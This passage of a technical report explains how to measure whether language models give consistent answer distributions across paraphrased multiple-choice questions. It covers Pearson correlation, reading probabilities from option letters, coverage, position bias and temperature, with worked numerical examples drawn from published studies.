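# Measuring whether a language model answers paraphrased questions alike: Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation and KL divergence

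## Answer distributions, paraphrases and what consistency means

Paraphrase consistency is the degree to which a language model gives the same answer to a question when only the wording changes. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, so its response to a multiple-choice question includes a probability for each option. A new wording can shift these probabilities even when the most likely option stays the same. Researchers commonly measure how similar two such responses are with Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation or Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which can give opposite results for the same pair of responses.

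### One question in two wordings

Take the question "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?" with the options nitrogen, oxygen, argon and carbon dioxide. A second version runs "What is the main component of the air around the Earth?", with the same four options in the same order. Suppose that a model responds to the first version with the probabilities p and to the second with q (invented numbers):

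p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.04)
q = (0.55, 0.35, 0.06, 0.04)

Each of these vectors is an *answer distribution*, the probabilities that a model gives to the K answer options of one question. The probabilities sum to 1, and here K is 4. The second version is a *paraphrase* of the first, a rewording meant to keep the question's meaning and therefore its right answer.

The *top answer* is the option with the highest probability, which is nitrogen for both wordings. An *answer flip* is a change of the top answer between two wordings, and there is none here. But the model's *confidence*, the probability of its top answer, has dropped from 0.70 to 0.55, and the other 0.15 has moved to oxygen. Someone who compared only the top answers would miss this shift and report perfect consistency.

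Confidence describes a single option. *Entropy* describes how spread out the whole distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely. With four options at 0.25 each, it is ln 4 = 1.386 nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) uses entropy and confidence in this sense. For the two vectors above, entropy rises from 0.87 to 0.99 nats. However, entropy doesn't depend on which option has which probability. Reversing the order of the numbers in p leaves the entropy at 0.87 but changes the top answer from nitrogen to carbon dioxide.

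Comparing p with q requires a measure that compares the two vectors option by option. Pearson correlation is high when q is close to an increasing linear function of p, Spearman correlation is high when both vectors rank the options in the same order, and KL divergence is zero only when the vectors are identical.

### What depends on the wording

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, each worded one way, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Readers who treat the score as a measure of what the model knows assume that it would be about the same if the questions were worded differently. Surveys of a model's political views or moral values rely on the same assumption with less support, because they have no answer key and report the answers themselves as findings.

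Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested both kinds of question on four model families. For each question, they computed the share of prompt variants that drew the most common answer, so a share of 1 means the answer never changed. When they paraphrased the instruction that accompanies the question, this share averaged 0.938 on questions with a fixed answer and 0.888 on questions about opinions and values. Shuffling the answer options gave much lower averages, 0.485 and 0.328 respectively. A study of wording therefore has to keep the options in a fixed order, or the effect of order will outweigh the effect of wording.

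The importance of consistency is clearest when researchers attribute a position to a model. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) examined attempts to place models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which positions countries by their answers to ten survey questions. For each of twelve models and each question, they added the spread of answers over random seeds to the spread over thirty prompts, then divided the sum by the spread between models. The result was above 1 in 49 of 117 valid model-question pairs, so the noise exceeded the differences that the map is supposed to show. The prompts varied the tone and persona in the instructions but kept the survey question the same, so this is evidence about framing more than about paraphrase. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing paraphrase,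 because it reworded the questionnaire itself by machine-translating it into German and back. GPT-3.5 scored 2.125 points further to the right on economics in Spanish than in English with the official wording, but the difference was −0.031 with the paraphrased wording.

Some measurements change less under paraphrase. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), paraphrased items reproduced the averages of 32 questionnaire scales with a correlation of 0.99 and a mean difference of 0.15 scale points. However, shifts in opposite directions on single items can cancel out within a scale, so individual answers can change a fair amount while the average stays stable.

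### How often answers change

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, counted how often models' answers to individual questions changed when the questions were paraphrased. They took about 53,000 four-option questions from six benchmarks: ARC-C, OpenBookQA and SciQ on science, RACE on reading comprehension, HellaSwag on picking the likely continuation of a passage, and MMLU on 57 subjects from history to law. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question. Then 34 models, from one with 560 million parameters up to Mistral Large, answered the original and the paraphrases. The options kept their order, and the researchers took the most probable token as the model's answer, so random sampling could not cause a change.

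Averaged over the models, around 70 to 85% of questions got the same answer in all six wordings. Models gave three different answers on 1.6 to 4.8% of questions, depending on the benchmark, and chose all four options on fewer than 1%.

These percentages are higher than the rate at which answers flip between two wordings, and the two measures are easy to confuse. Six wordings make 15 pairs. If five wordings get one answer and the sixth gets another, the question counts as inconsistent although only 5 of its 15 pairs flip. If the wordings split evenly between two answers, 9 pairs flip. By this arithmetic, two wordings picked at random would get different answers on at least 5 to 10% of questions and at most 20%. The share of inconsistent questions also depends on the number of paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues found that the share of questions with a single answer fell with every paraphrase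 they added.

They also found that a consistent model is not necessarily accurate. Accuracy and consistency had a correlation of 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters, but −0.51 among smaller ones. This may be because some of the smaller models print the same option number whatever the question, which would make them perfectly consistent but inaccurate. Six models at the bottom of the accuracy table have almost identical scores on each benchmark, all between 0.22 and 0.27, as one would expect from such models.

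A single wording of each question was good enough for comparing models with each other. The rankings on original and paraphrased questions agreed closely on all six benchmarks, with a Kendall's τ (a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical orders) above 0.9. Absolute scores were less stable. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases.

A model's accuracy can stay steady across paraphrases even when its results on individual questions change. In a newer study, *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They marked each free-form answer as correct or incorrect, with a third label on the factual benchmarks for declining to answer. Average accuracy over the paraphrases stayed within 7.3 percentage points of accuracy on the original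 wording, yet in the worst case 47.6% of a model's paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. For example, Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both on the original questions and by majority vote over the wordings. The majority result differed from the original result on 23% of questions, but the model gained as many correct answers as it lost.

Larger models in that study generally changed less. GPT-4.1 produced conflicting results on 15% of sets from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, against 47.6% for the smallest Qwen-3 model. Small rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often a model changes its answer when the question stays the same. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports this *same-wording baseline*, the value a measure takes when an identical question is repeated. Three frontier models, deciding clinical cases in which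 values conflict, flipped on fewer than 9% of paraphrases on average and on 3% of exact repeats, so wording accounts for less than six percentage points of the flip rate. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models each gave matching moral verdicts on nine or ten out of ten paraphrase pairs, but ten pairs are too few to distinguish a flip rate of 2% from one of 15%.

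All these counts of changed answers leave out how much the probabilities change. When the top answer changes, a fall in its probability from 0.26 to 0.24 counts the same as a fall from 0.94 to 0.03, and shifts that leave the top answer unchanged aren't counted at all.

### The probability of an answer and the probability of the question

A language model assigns a probability to any text, including the text of a question. If x is the wording of a question and a is one of its answers, P(x) is the probability of that exact string of words, and P(a | x) is the probability of the answer given the question. Answer distributions consist of P(a | x) values. P(x) is unrelated to consistency in the sense used so far.

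Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, objected to comparing text probabilities, P(x) alone, across languages to find out which language is harder to model. They took about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions by human translators, and used small models to score every sentence by its average negative log-probability per token. If the score depended only on meaning, the four German versions would have scored about the same, but their scores clearly differed. For 47% of the sentences, the English score fell within the range of the four German scores, so the choice of German version determined which language looked easier to model.

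*Apples to Apples?* (2026) replies that the assumption that paraphrases deserve similar probabilities is "flawed". It argues that there is no theoretical reason for two paraphrases to match each other more closely than they match a translation, because paraphrases rarely carry exactly the same information. For example, "Do you know how to play chess?" is about knowing the rules, while "Can you play chess?" can also be about whether you have a board at hand or whether this is a suitable moment. The reply is a little unfair to Poelman and de Lhoneux, who had proposed equal scores as a hypothesis and then rejected it. The two papers are close in substance, since both hold that the probability of a text depends on its form.

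None of this rules out comparing answer distributions, because the probability of the question cancels out in P(a | x) = P(x, a) / P(x), where P(x, a) is the probability of the question followed by that answer. Say one wording has a probability of 10⁻¹² and another is a thousand times less likely, at 10⁻¹⁵. If the question followed by "nitrogen" has a probability of 7 × 10⁻¹³ in the common wording and 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ in the rare one, the probability of "nitrogen" given the question is 0.70 in both cases.

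In the chess example, a person who knows the rules but has no board might reasonably say yes to one question and no to the other, and a model that did so would be responding to a real difference in meaning. A flip is a fault only if the right answer stayed the same. An answer key can confirm this for factual questions, but for opinions we have to rely on people to judge whether two wordings mean the same thing. That judgement is imperfect even for factual and mathematical questions. When Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 of their paraphrase pairs, agreement that both versions asked the same thing ranged from 92 to 98%.

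### Four pairs to judge

If the wordings are sound, only the answer distributions remain to be compared. Each of the four pairs below comes from one question with four options.

| Pair | First wording (p) | Second wording (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22) | (0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28) |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.97, 0.02, 0.007, 0.003) |
| 3 | (0.94, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) | (0.94, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03) |
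| 4 | (0.94, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) | (0.03, 0.94, 0.02, 0.01) |

Counting answer flips ignores the model's confidence. By that measure, pairs 2 and 3 are consistent and pairs 1 and 4 are not. But in pair 1 the model is close to guessing under both wordings, and in pair 2 its confidence goes from 0.40 to 0.97.

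## How a model's answer becomes a probability vector

In the four pairs above, the paraphrases are sound and the probabilities are known. In practice, researchers have to produce both before they compute any statistic, and their choices can change how consistent a model looks.

### Writing and checking paraphrases

Researchers commonly have a language model write the paraphrases and then check that the meaning is unchanged. For *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used GPT-4 to paraphrase the questions in ValueConsistency, a dataset covering topics such as euthanasia and Thanksgiving. They read all the English paraphrases and removed 3 of 657 on controversial topics and none of 396 on uncontroversial ones. In one rejected pair, the first question was whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented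 immigrants, and the second was whether offering one is the government's responsibility. The check on the Chinese, German and Japanese questions was much weaker, showing only that 546 annotators judged the paraphrases equivalent more often than chance would predict.

Medical questions need more care, because one word can reverse a diagnosis. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, note that software for scoring text similarity may rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as close matches. They therefore tested for entailment, which is whether one text must be true if the other is. GPT-4o mini wrote ten variations of each of 200 questions. Three entailment models compared each variation with its original in both directions, and 1,776 of the 2,000 variations passed with at least two of the models. Two language models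 and one clinician then reviewed these independently. The language models rejected 23 and the clinician reinstated 8 of those, leaving 1,761.

The automatic filter removed 224 variations, and all the later review removed another 15. The clinician saw only the variations that passed the filter, so it is unclear how many of the 224 were good paraphrases. If the filter favours rewordings close to the original, the surviving set is an easier test than the questions real users would type, and models will look more consistent on it.

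### Reading the option letters

The usual prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D and ends with "Answer:". Researchers read off the probabilities m that the model gives to the option letters as its next token (piece of text) and rescale them to sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{m_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} m_j}$$

Alkaeed and colleagues did this with five letters, A to E, and kept the options in the same order for every variation. They interpret the result as the model's relative preference among the options, which is sensible because the formula ignores everything else the model might have written.

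A model may have separate tokens for "A" and " A" (with a space before it), and the probabilities of both count toward option A. If an answer spans several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. For a model that writes numbers digit by digit, *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) calculates the probability of "23" by multiplying the probability of "2" by the probability of "3" after "2". It counts "2" as the whole answer only if the text ends there.

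The sum in the denominator is the *coverage*, the share of probability that falls on valid answers, and rescaling discards it. Suppose the letters have probabilities of 0.63, 0.18, 0.054 and 0.036 under one wording, a coverage of 0.90. Under a second wording they have 0.007, 0.002, 0.0006 and 0.0004, a coverage of 0.01. Both rescale to (0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.04), so every measure in this report would show perfect agreement. But under the second wording the model would almost certainly begin its response with something else, perhaps the first word of an explanation or a refusal.

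Low coverage is common in smaller models. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first token was an option letter on 9.5% of MMLU questions. When they started the model's reply with a phrase ending in "my answer is:", the share rose to 99.3%. The same method raised Phi-4's share only from 10.7% to 41.2%. However, the letters' probabilities can be informative even when they are low. When the most probable letter was counted as the answer and all other tokens were ignored, Llama-3.1-8B got 63.1% of the MMLU questions right without the opening phrase and 68.4% with it.

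Rescaling the letter probabilities to sum to 1 can greatly change a model's measured calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, calculated this error with raw and with rescaled probabilities for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The two errors differed by 0.149 on average. In the worst case, Mistral-7B on a sentiment task, the error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with rescaled ones. The average difference was 0.085 when the instruction came before the question and 0.247 when the prompt included three worked examples. Coverage, the total raw probability on the answer letters, evidently depends on the prompt, so a study of paraphrases should report it for each wording.

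An interface may also return only the most likely tokens, leaving some options off the list. Even with the top 200 tokens from models they ran themselves, Karmakar and Chatterjee found the complete set of letters for only 78.6% of questions in MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, although the missing letters had very little probability. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses the top 20 tokens and gives each missing option an equal share of the probability outside them, capped at the probability of the least likely option on the list. If A has 0.90, B has 0.06 and 0.03 lies outside the top 20, then C and D get 0.015 each before rescaling. The rule produces this tie, so it isn't evidence that the model gives C and D equal probability. If no option has a usable probability, the method substitutes a uniform distribution, so two wordings that both fail in this way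 get identical vectors.

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* flags cases with coverage below 0.90 and leaves them out of any analysis that needs the full distribution, instead of filling the gaps. This is safer for comparing wordings, provided the researchers also count the exclusions. A paraphrase that makes a model stop answering with a letter has changed the model's behaviour, even if the remaining letter probabilities keep their proportions.

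### When the first token is not the answer

The letter with the highest probability may also differ from the answer the model writes. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example of a reply that starts with the token "A" because its first words are "A possible answer could be C". *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable letter with the written answer in six models. On opinion questions, the two differed in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals caused many of the mismatches. On MMLU, the mismatch rate ranged from 9.0% to 51.4% across models. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers generally scored better on MMLU than first-token choices.

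Measuring consistency from first tokens can exaggerate a model's instability. Wang and colleagues asked six models each opinion question ten times with the options shuffled, and in five of the models the written answers varied less than the first-token answers.

Those models are now more than two years old, but newer models have the same problem. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five newer models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to reason before answering science questions from ARC-Challenge, then scored the first character of each reply. Average accuracy fell from 0.796 to 0.142, below the 0.25 of random guessing. Searching the same replies for phrases such as "Final answer" raised it to 0.755, because the models had mostly answered correctly, but not in the first character. These newer tests, including those of Cappelletti and colleagues, only cover models with up to 14 billion parameters,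 so they are weak evidence about the largest current models.

Two methods partly solve this problem. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) suggests reading the probabilities after a fixed opening to the reply, as Cappelletti and colleagues do. *The First Token Knows* (2026) lets the model write its own opening and reads the first token with real content, skipping labels such as "Answer:". With either method, it's worth generating full replies to a sample of questions to check that the written answers match the letters.

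### Sampling when probabilities are unavailable

Access to token probabilities depends on the developer, the model and the date. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, obtained the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o but lists Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 as offering no such access. But *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) read the top 20 from Gemini 2.0 Flash, perhaps through a different interface. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (March 2026) reported that OpenAI and some other developers gave limited access to the most likely tokens, while others gave none. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so anyone planning a study has to check the interface of the exact model they intend to use.

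Alternatively, one can ask the model the same question many times and count its answers. If 20 replies include 14 that answer nitrogen, 4 oxygen, 1 argon and 1 carbon dioxide, the estimated answer distribution is (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05). The error in this estimate shrinks as the number of replies grows.

Models that reason before answering need this treatment even when token probabilities are available. If z is a chain of reasoning, the probability of an answer is an average over all the chains the model might produce:

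$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, z)$$

If 70% of the reasoning chains conclude that the answer is nitrogen and give its letter a probability of 0.99, while the rest conclude otherwise and give it 0.01, the overall probability of nitrogen is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696. Someone who reads the letter probabilities after a single chain gets 0.99 or 0.01 rather than 0.696. *Do Stop Me Now* skipped the reasoning by giving two such models an empty thinking section and reading the next-token probabilities. The resulting vector describes what the model would say without thinking.

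A third approach is to ask the model to state its probabilities in words, which can give a very different result. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B name one flight destination at a time and also write out a whole distribution. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions was 0.61 or 0.64, depending on the sampling settings. This measure is 0 for identical distributions and has a maximum of 0.69 with natural logarithms or 1 with base 2. A comparison between wordings should therefore never use a sampled distribution for one wording and a stated distribution for the other.

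Token probabilities also vary between identical requests. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) sent ChatGPT the same request several times, asking it to grade a piece of research. One reply gave three stars a probability of 90% and four stars 10%, and the next gave them 82% and 18%. A same-wording baseline is therefore as necessary for probabilities as it is for counts of answer flips.

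### Matching the options by content

Comparing two answer distributions assumes that the first number in each refers to the same option. That fails when a study shuffles the options. Take an extreme case, a model that puts 0.85 on the letter A and 0.05 on each of the others, whatever the question:

| Option | First wording | Second wording, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| nitrogen | A: 0.85 | B: 0.05 |
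| oxygen | B: 0.05 | D: 0.05 |
| argon | C: 0.05 | A: 0.85 |
| carbon dioxide | D: 0.05 | C: 0.05 |

If the probabilities are listed by letter, both vectors are (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) and their Pearson correlation is 1. If they are listed by content, the second vector becomes (0.05, 0.05, 0.85, 0.05) and the correlation is −1/3. Random shuffling puts the same option first in both wordings a quarter of the time, so the average correlation by content is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × (−1/3) = 0. Listing by letter therefore makes the model look perfectly consistent when its answers are actually random with respect to content.

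Comparing answers by position can also make a consistent model look inconsistent. A model that always puts 0.85 on nitrogen, wherever that option appears, is perfectly consistent, but a comparison by position gives it an average correlation of 0. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues randomised the order of the options for each question to counter position bias. If they also used different orders for different wordings of a sentence, their correlations measure consistency only if they first matched the options by content.

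Keeping the options in a fixed order avoids the matching problem but hides position bias. If nitrogen is always at A, a model that always picks A gives the same vector for every wording, just as a model that reliably identified nitrogen would. A better design runs both wordings through the same four rotations of the options, so that each option appears once in each position, and averages the probabilities by content. The model that always picks A then gives each gas an average probability of 0.25, which correctly reflects that its choice doesn't depend on the gas.

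Real models have milder versions of this bias. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran MMLU four times, putting every right answer at A, then B, then C, then D, and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. When the models answered directly, the gap was 3.6 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 15.3 for Qwen3-1.7B. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut the gap to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4 and 5.1 for Qwen3-1.7B but left it at 3.6 for GPT-5.2. With the same prompt in Chinese, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points. Li and colleagues call models with extended reasoning "nearly immune", but on multiple-choice questions they tested only DeepSeek models in that mode.

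No single correction fits every model, because the direction of the bias varies. In *SCOPE* (2025), older versions of ChatGPT, LLaMA and Gemini Flash tended to choose the first option most often, while *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoid D. That paper also notes that moving the right answer around can't distinguish a bias against the letter D from a bias against the last position, because D is always the last option.

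### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. At temperature T, a model with the answer distribution p picks option i with probability

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j^{1/T}}$$

At T = 1, the formula leaves p unchanged. For p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.04), the top answer's probability is 0.48 at T = 2 and 0.92 at T = 0.5, and it approaches 1 as T approaches 0.

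Many evaluations use temperature 0 to make their results repeatable, but repeated sampling then gives the same answer every time, apart from small technical variations. In pair 2 of the table at the end of the previous section, both wordings would give (1, 0, 0, 0), and the large rise in confidence would disappear. Pair 1 would become (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), as though the model had been certain both times. The vectors would show only whether the answer changed, and more elaborate statistics couldn't recover the rest. Estimating p by sampling therefore requires temperature 1.

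A model computes token probabilities before it picks a token, so a full distribution is available even at temperature 0. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues recorded one for each question at that setting. Some software may adjust the probabilities for temperature before reporting them, though. *D-Models and E-Models* (2026) set the temperature to 1.0 to obtain the raw values, which is the safe choice because the adjustment then changes nothing.

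A study can also collect one answer per wording at temperature 0 and build a distribution from those answers. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) classified each text with 30 rephrasings of the instructions and averaged the results, with an extra "N/A" class for invalid replies. If 24 rephrasings lead to one class and 6 to another, the distribution is (0.8, 0.2), and its entropy indicates how much the wording matters for that text. This distribution can't show whether the model gave an answer a probability of 0.51 or 0.99 under a particular wording.

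## Pearson correlation of two probability vectors

Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Researchers usually apply it to many cases at once, such as the heights and weights of a hundred people or a model's scores on many questions. When they compare two answer distributions, the cases are the K options of a single question, so a question with four options gives only four pairs of numbers.

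### The formula and its geometry

The probabilities in an answer distribution sum to 1, so their mean is always 1/K. The correlation of p and q is therefore

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} (p_i - \tfrac{1}{K})(q_i - \tfrac{1}{K})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{K} (p_i - \tfrac{1}{K})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{K} (q_i - \tfrac{1}{K})^2}}$$

In the question about the Earth's atmosphere, p was (0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.04) and q was (0.55, 0.35, 0.06, 0.04). Subtracting 0.25 from every entry gives (0.45, −0.05, −0.19, −0.21) and (0.30, 0.10, −0.19, −0.21). The products of matching entries add up to 0.2102, and the sums of squares are 0.2852 and 0.1802. So r = 0.2102 / √(0.2852 × 0.1802) = 0.93.

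Multiplying out the brackets turns the numerator of r into Σpᵢqᵢ − 1/K. The sum is the probability that two answers match if one is sampled from each distribution, so the numerator is the amount by which this probability exceeds 1/K, the value for a model that guesses uniformly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) averages the same probability over questions to get the observed agreement between two models.

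Each centred vector is also an arrow from the uniform distribution to p or q, and r is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The angle here is 22°. An arrow's direction depends on which options have probabilities above or below 1/K, and on the relative sizes of those gaps. Its length is the distance from uniform, which is 0.53 for p, 0.42 for q and 0.87 for a model that puts all its probability on one of four options. The formula divides by both lengths, so r depends only on direction.

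This means that r can't detect a loss of confidence if all the options move toward 1/K in proportion. Mix p with the uniform distribution, keeping a share λ of the original:

$$q_i = \lambda p_i + \frac{1-\lambda}{K} \quad\Rightarrow\quad q_i - \frac{1}{K} = \lambda\left(p_i - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Mixing a non-uniform distribution p over four answers with the uniform distribution gives λp + (1 − λ)/4, which multiplies each probability's deviation from the mean by λ. The correlation r between the original distribution and the mixture is therefore exactly 1 for any λ above 0. With λ = 0.1, the distribution (0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.04) becomes (0.295, 0.245, 0.231, 0.229). The model's confidence in the first answer has fallen almost to chance, but r is still 1. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues used Pearson correlation to assess "confidence consistency", a misleading name for a statistic that can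 miss such a large change in confidence.

Multiplying all the letter probabilities by a constant leaves r unchanged, so r doesn't reflect a fall in coverage even if researchers don't rescale the probabilities.

Some researchers have chosen r because it ignores scale. In knowledge distillation, a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher", usually by minimising the KL divergence between their output distributions. Huang, You and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Distillation from A Stronger Teacher*, argued that an exact match is too hard for a small student and that only the teacher's relative preferences matter. They replaced KL divergence with 1 − r and added a second correlation, computed for each class across images. With this method, an 18-layer student of a 152-layer teacher reached 72.24% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, compared with 71.12%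 using KL divergence.

That use of r is reasonable because the student also trained on the correct labels, which gave it a separate signal about how confident to be. A paraphrase study that reports only r has no separate information about confidence.

### How few options limit r

With two options, the centred vectors are (a, −a) and (b, −b). They lie on the same line, so r is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If either distribution is exactly 50/50, its centred vector is zero and r is undefined.

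| First wording | Second wording | r |
|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | −1 |
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.99, 0.01) | +1 |

Goel and colleagues give almost the same pairs to show what a comparison of top answers misses. Pearson correlation uses the full probabilities, but on yes-or-no questions it misses the same things, because it shows only whether the top answer changed.

With more than two options, r can take values between −1 and 1, but it is still very noisy. Three numbers specify a centred vector with four entries, because the entries must sum to zero. These vectors therefore lie in three-dimensional space, where the cosine of the angle between two random directions is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. If a model's two answer distributions, once centred, pointed in unrelated random directions, r would still exceed 0.5 on a quarter of questions and 0.9 on one in twenty.

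This result dates back to Student's *Probable Error of a Correlation Coefficient* (1908), which used the heights and left middle finger lengths of 3,000 criminals, divided into samples of four. To get data with no true correlation, Student paired the heights in each sample with the finger lengths in the next one. The 750 resulting values of r were spread almost evenly between −1 and 1. Their standard deviation was 0.551, compared with 0.577 for a perfectly even spread, and he attributed the shortfall to the coarse grouping of his measurements. For samples of eight, he found a variance of 0.139, close to the 1/7 (about 0.143) expected from his general formula, 1/(n − 1).

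Student's formula assumes normally distributed data, and answer probabilities aren't normal. But the same variance holds without that assumption if one vector's entries are randomly relabelled. Let u and v be the two centred vectors, each scaled to length 1, so that r = Σuᵢvᵢ. Shuffle the entries of v and average over all possible orders. The average of r is 0. The average of vᵢ² is 1/K, and because the entries of v sum to zero, the average of vᵢvⱼ for two different options is −1/(K(K − 1)). The products uᵢuⱼ over all pairs of different options add up to −1, so

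$$\overline{r^2} = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{K(K-1)} = \frac{1}{K-1}$$

The standard deviation of r for unrelated answers is therefore 0.58 with four options and 0.33 with ten, so r from a single question provides almost no evidence of consistency. Averaging r over 100 independent four-option questions reduces the standard error to about 0.06, and averaging over 1,000 reduces it to about 0.02.

Sampling noise affects r most when a model is close to guessing, because small errors can easily change which options appear more likely. Suppose a model's answer distribution is always (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22), and a researcher estimates it twice, each time from 20 sampled answers. The sampling error is much larger than the differences between the options, so the average r between the two estimates is only about 0.05, even though the distribution hasn't changed. For a model at (0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.04),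 the average is above 0.9. A low mean r is therefore hard to interpret without the same-wording baseline.

### From mean correlation to a rate of agreement

For confident models, the mean of r has a simple interpretation. Suppose that each wording puts all its probability on one option. If the top answers agree, the vectors are identical and r = 1. If they differ, no option has probability under both wordings, so Σpᵢqᵢ = 0 and

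$$r = \frac{0 - 1/K}{1 - 1/K} = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With four options this is −1/3, the value that appeared when a model always chose the letter A and the options were shuffled. Pair 4, where a probability of 0.94 moves from one option to another, is close to this, at −0.30. Two confident answers that disagree completely therefore have only a mildly negative correlation, while pair 1, where the probabilities in a near-uniform distribution are slightly rearranged, has a correlation of −1.

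If A is the share of questions on which the top answers agree, the mean correlation is

$$\bar r = A - \frac{1-A}{K-1} = \frac{A - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}, \qquad A = \frac{\bar r\,(K-1) + 1}{K}$$

The middle expression is the standard correction for chance agreement. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) uses it for a different kind of consistency. Ten models each produced something with a given property, such as a multiple-choice question whose right answer is "none of the above", and then responded to their own output. Chance agreement was 1/2 on the yes-or-no tests and 1/K when the model had to pick a particular option out of K, so the paper rescales each raw score to make 0 mean chance agreement and 1 mean perfect agreement. In the confident case, averaging r gives the same score without an explicit correction.

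Mean r is easier to interpret when converted back to A. On four-option questions, a mean of 0.9 corresponds to 92.5% agreement and a mean of 0 corresponds to 25%. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues reported a mean of 0.76 across paraphrases for Qwen-7B, which usually gave its top answer a probability above 0.95. With four classes, that corresponds to agreement on roughly 82% of pairs. The model was right only a third of the time, so it must have repeated the same wrong answer in about half of all pairs.

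The conversion is exact whenever the probability outside the top answer is spread evenly, even when confidence is low, because such a distribution is a mixture of total certainty and the uniform distribution. For example, (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) against (0.20, 0.40, 0.20, 0.20) also gives −1/3. The conversion fails when two options are nearly tied. If (0.50, 0.45, 0.03, 0.02) becomes (0.45, 0.50, 0.03, 0.02), the top answer flips but r is 0.99. A high r arguably describes such a small change better than a count of disagreements does, but anyone who converts a mean r into a rate of agreement would count the flip as a match.

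Correcting for chance at 1/K also doesn't remove the agreement that comes from answering correctly. If a model answers 90% of four-option questions correctly under each wording and makes its errors independently, both answers are correct on 81% of questions and are the same wrong option on a further 0.3%, so mean r is 0.75. At 50% accuracy, mean r is 0.11.

Goel and colleagues designed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement to remove this effect. It subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the given accuracy would reach, so it would be 0 in both cases. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) applies it to a single model's answers in different languages, on the grounds that high agreement between two languages is trivial when the model is 95% accurate in both. But someone who wants to know whether users get the same answer in either wording should count two correct answers as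 consistency. The adjusted measure is more useful for checking whether a model repeats its mistakes.

### Small probabilities and the effect of logarithms

In pair 3, the top answer keeps its probability of 0.94, while the other three options go from (0.03, 0.02, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.02, 0.03). Their order has completely reversed. The calculation is

$$r = \frac{0.8846 - 0.25}{0.8850 - 0.25} = 0.999$$

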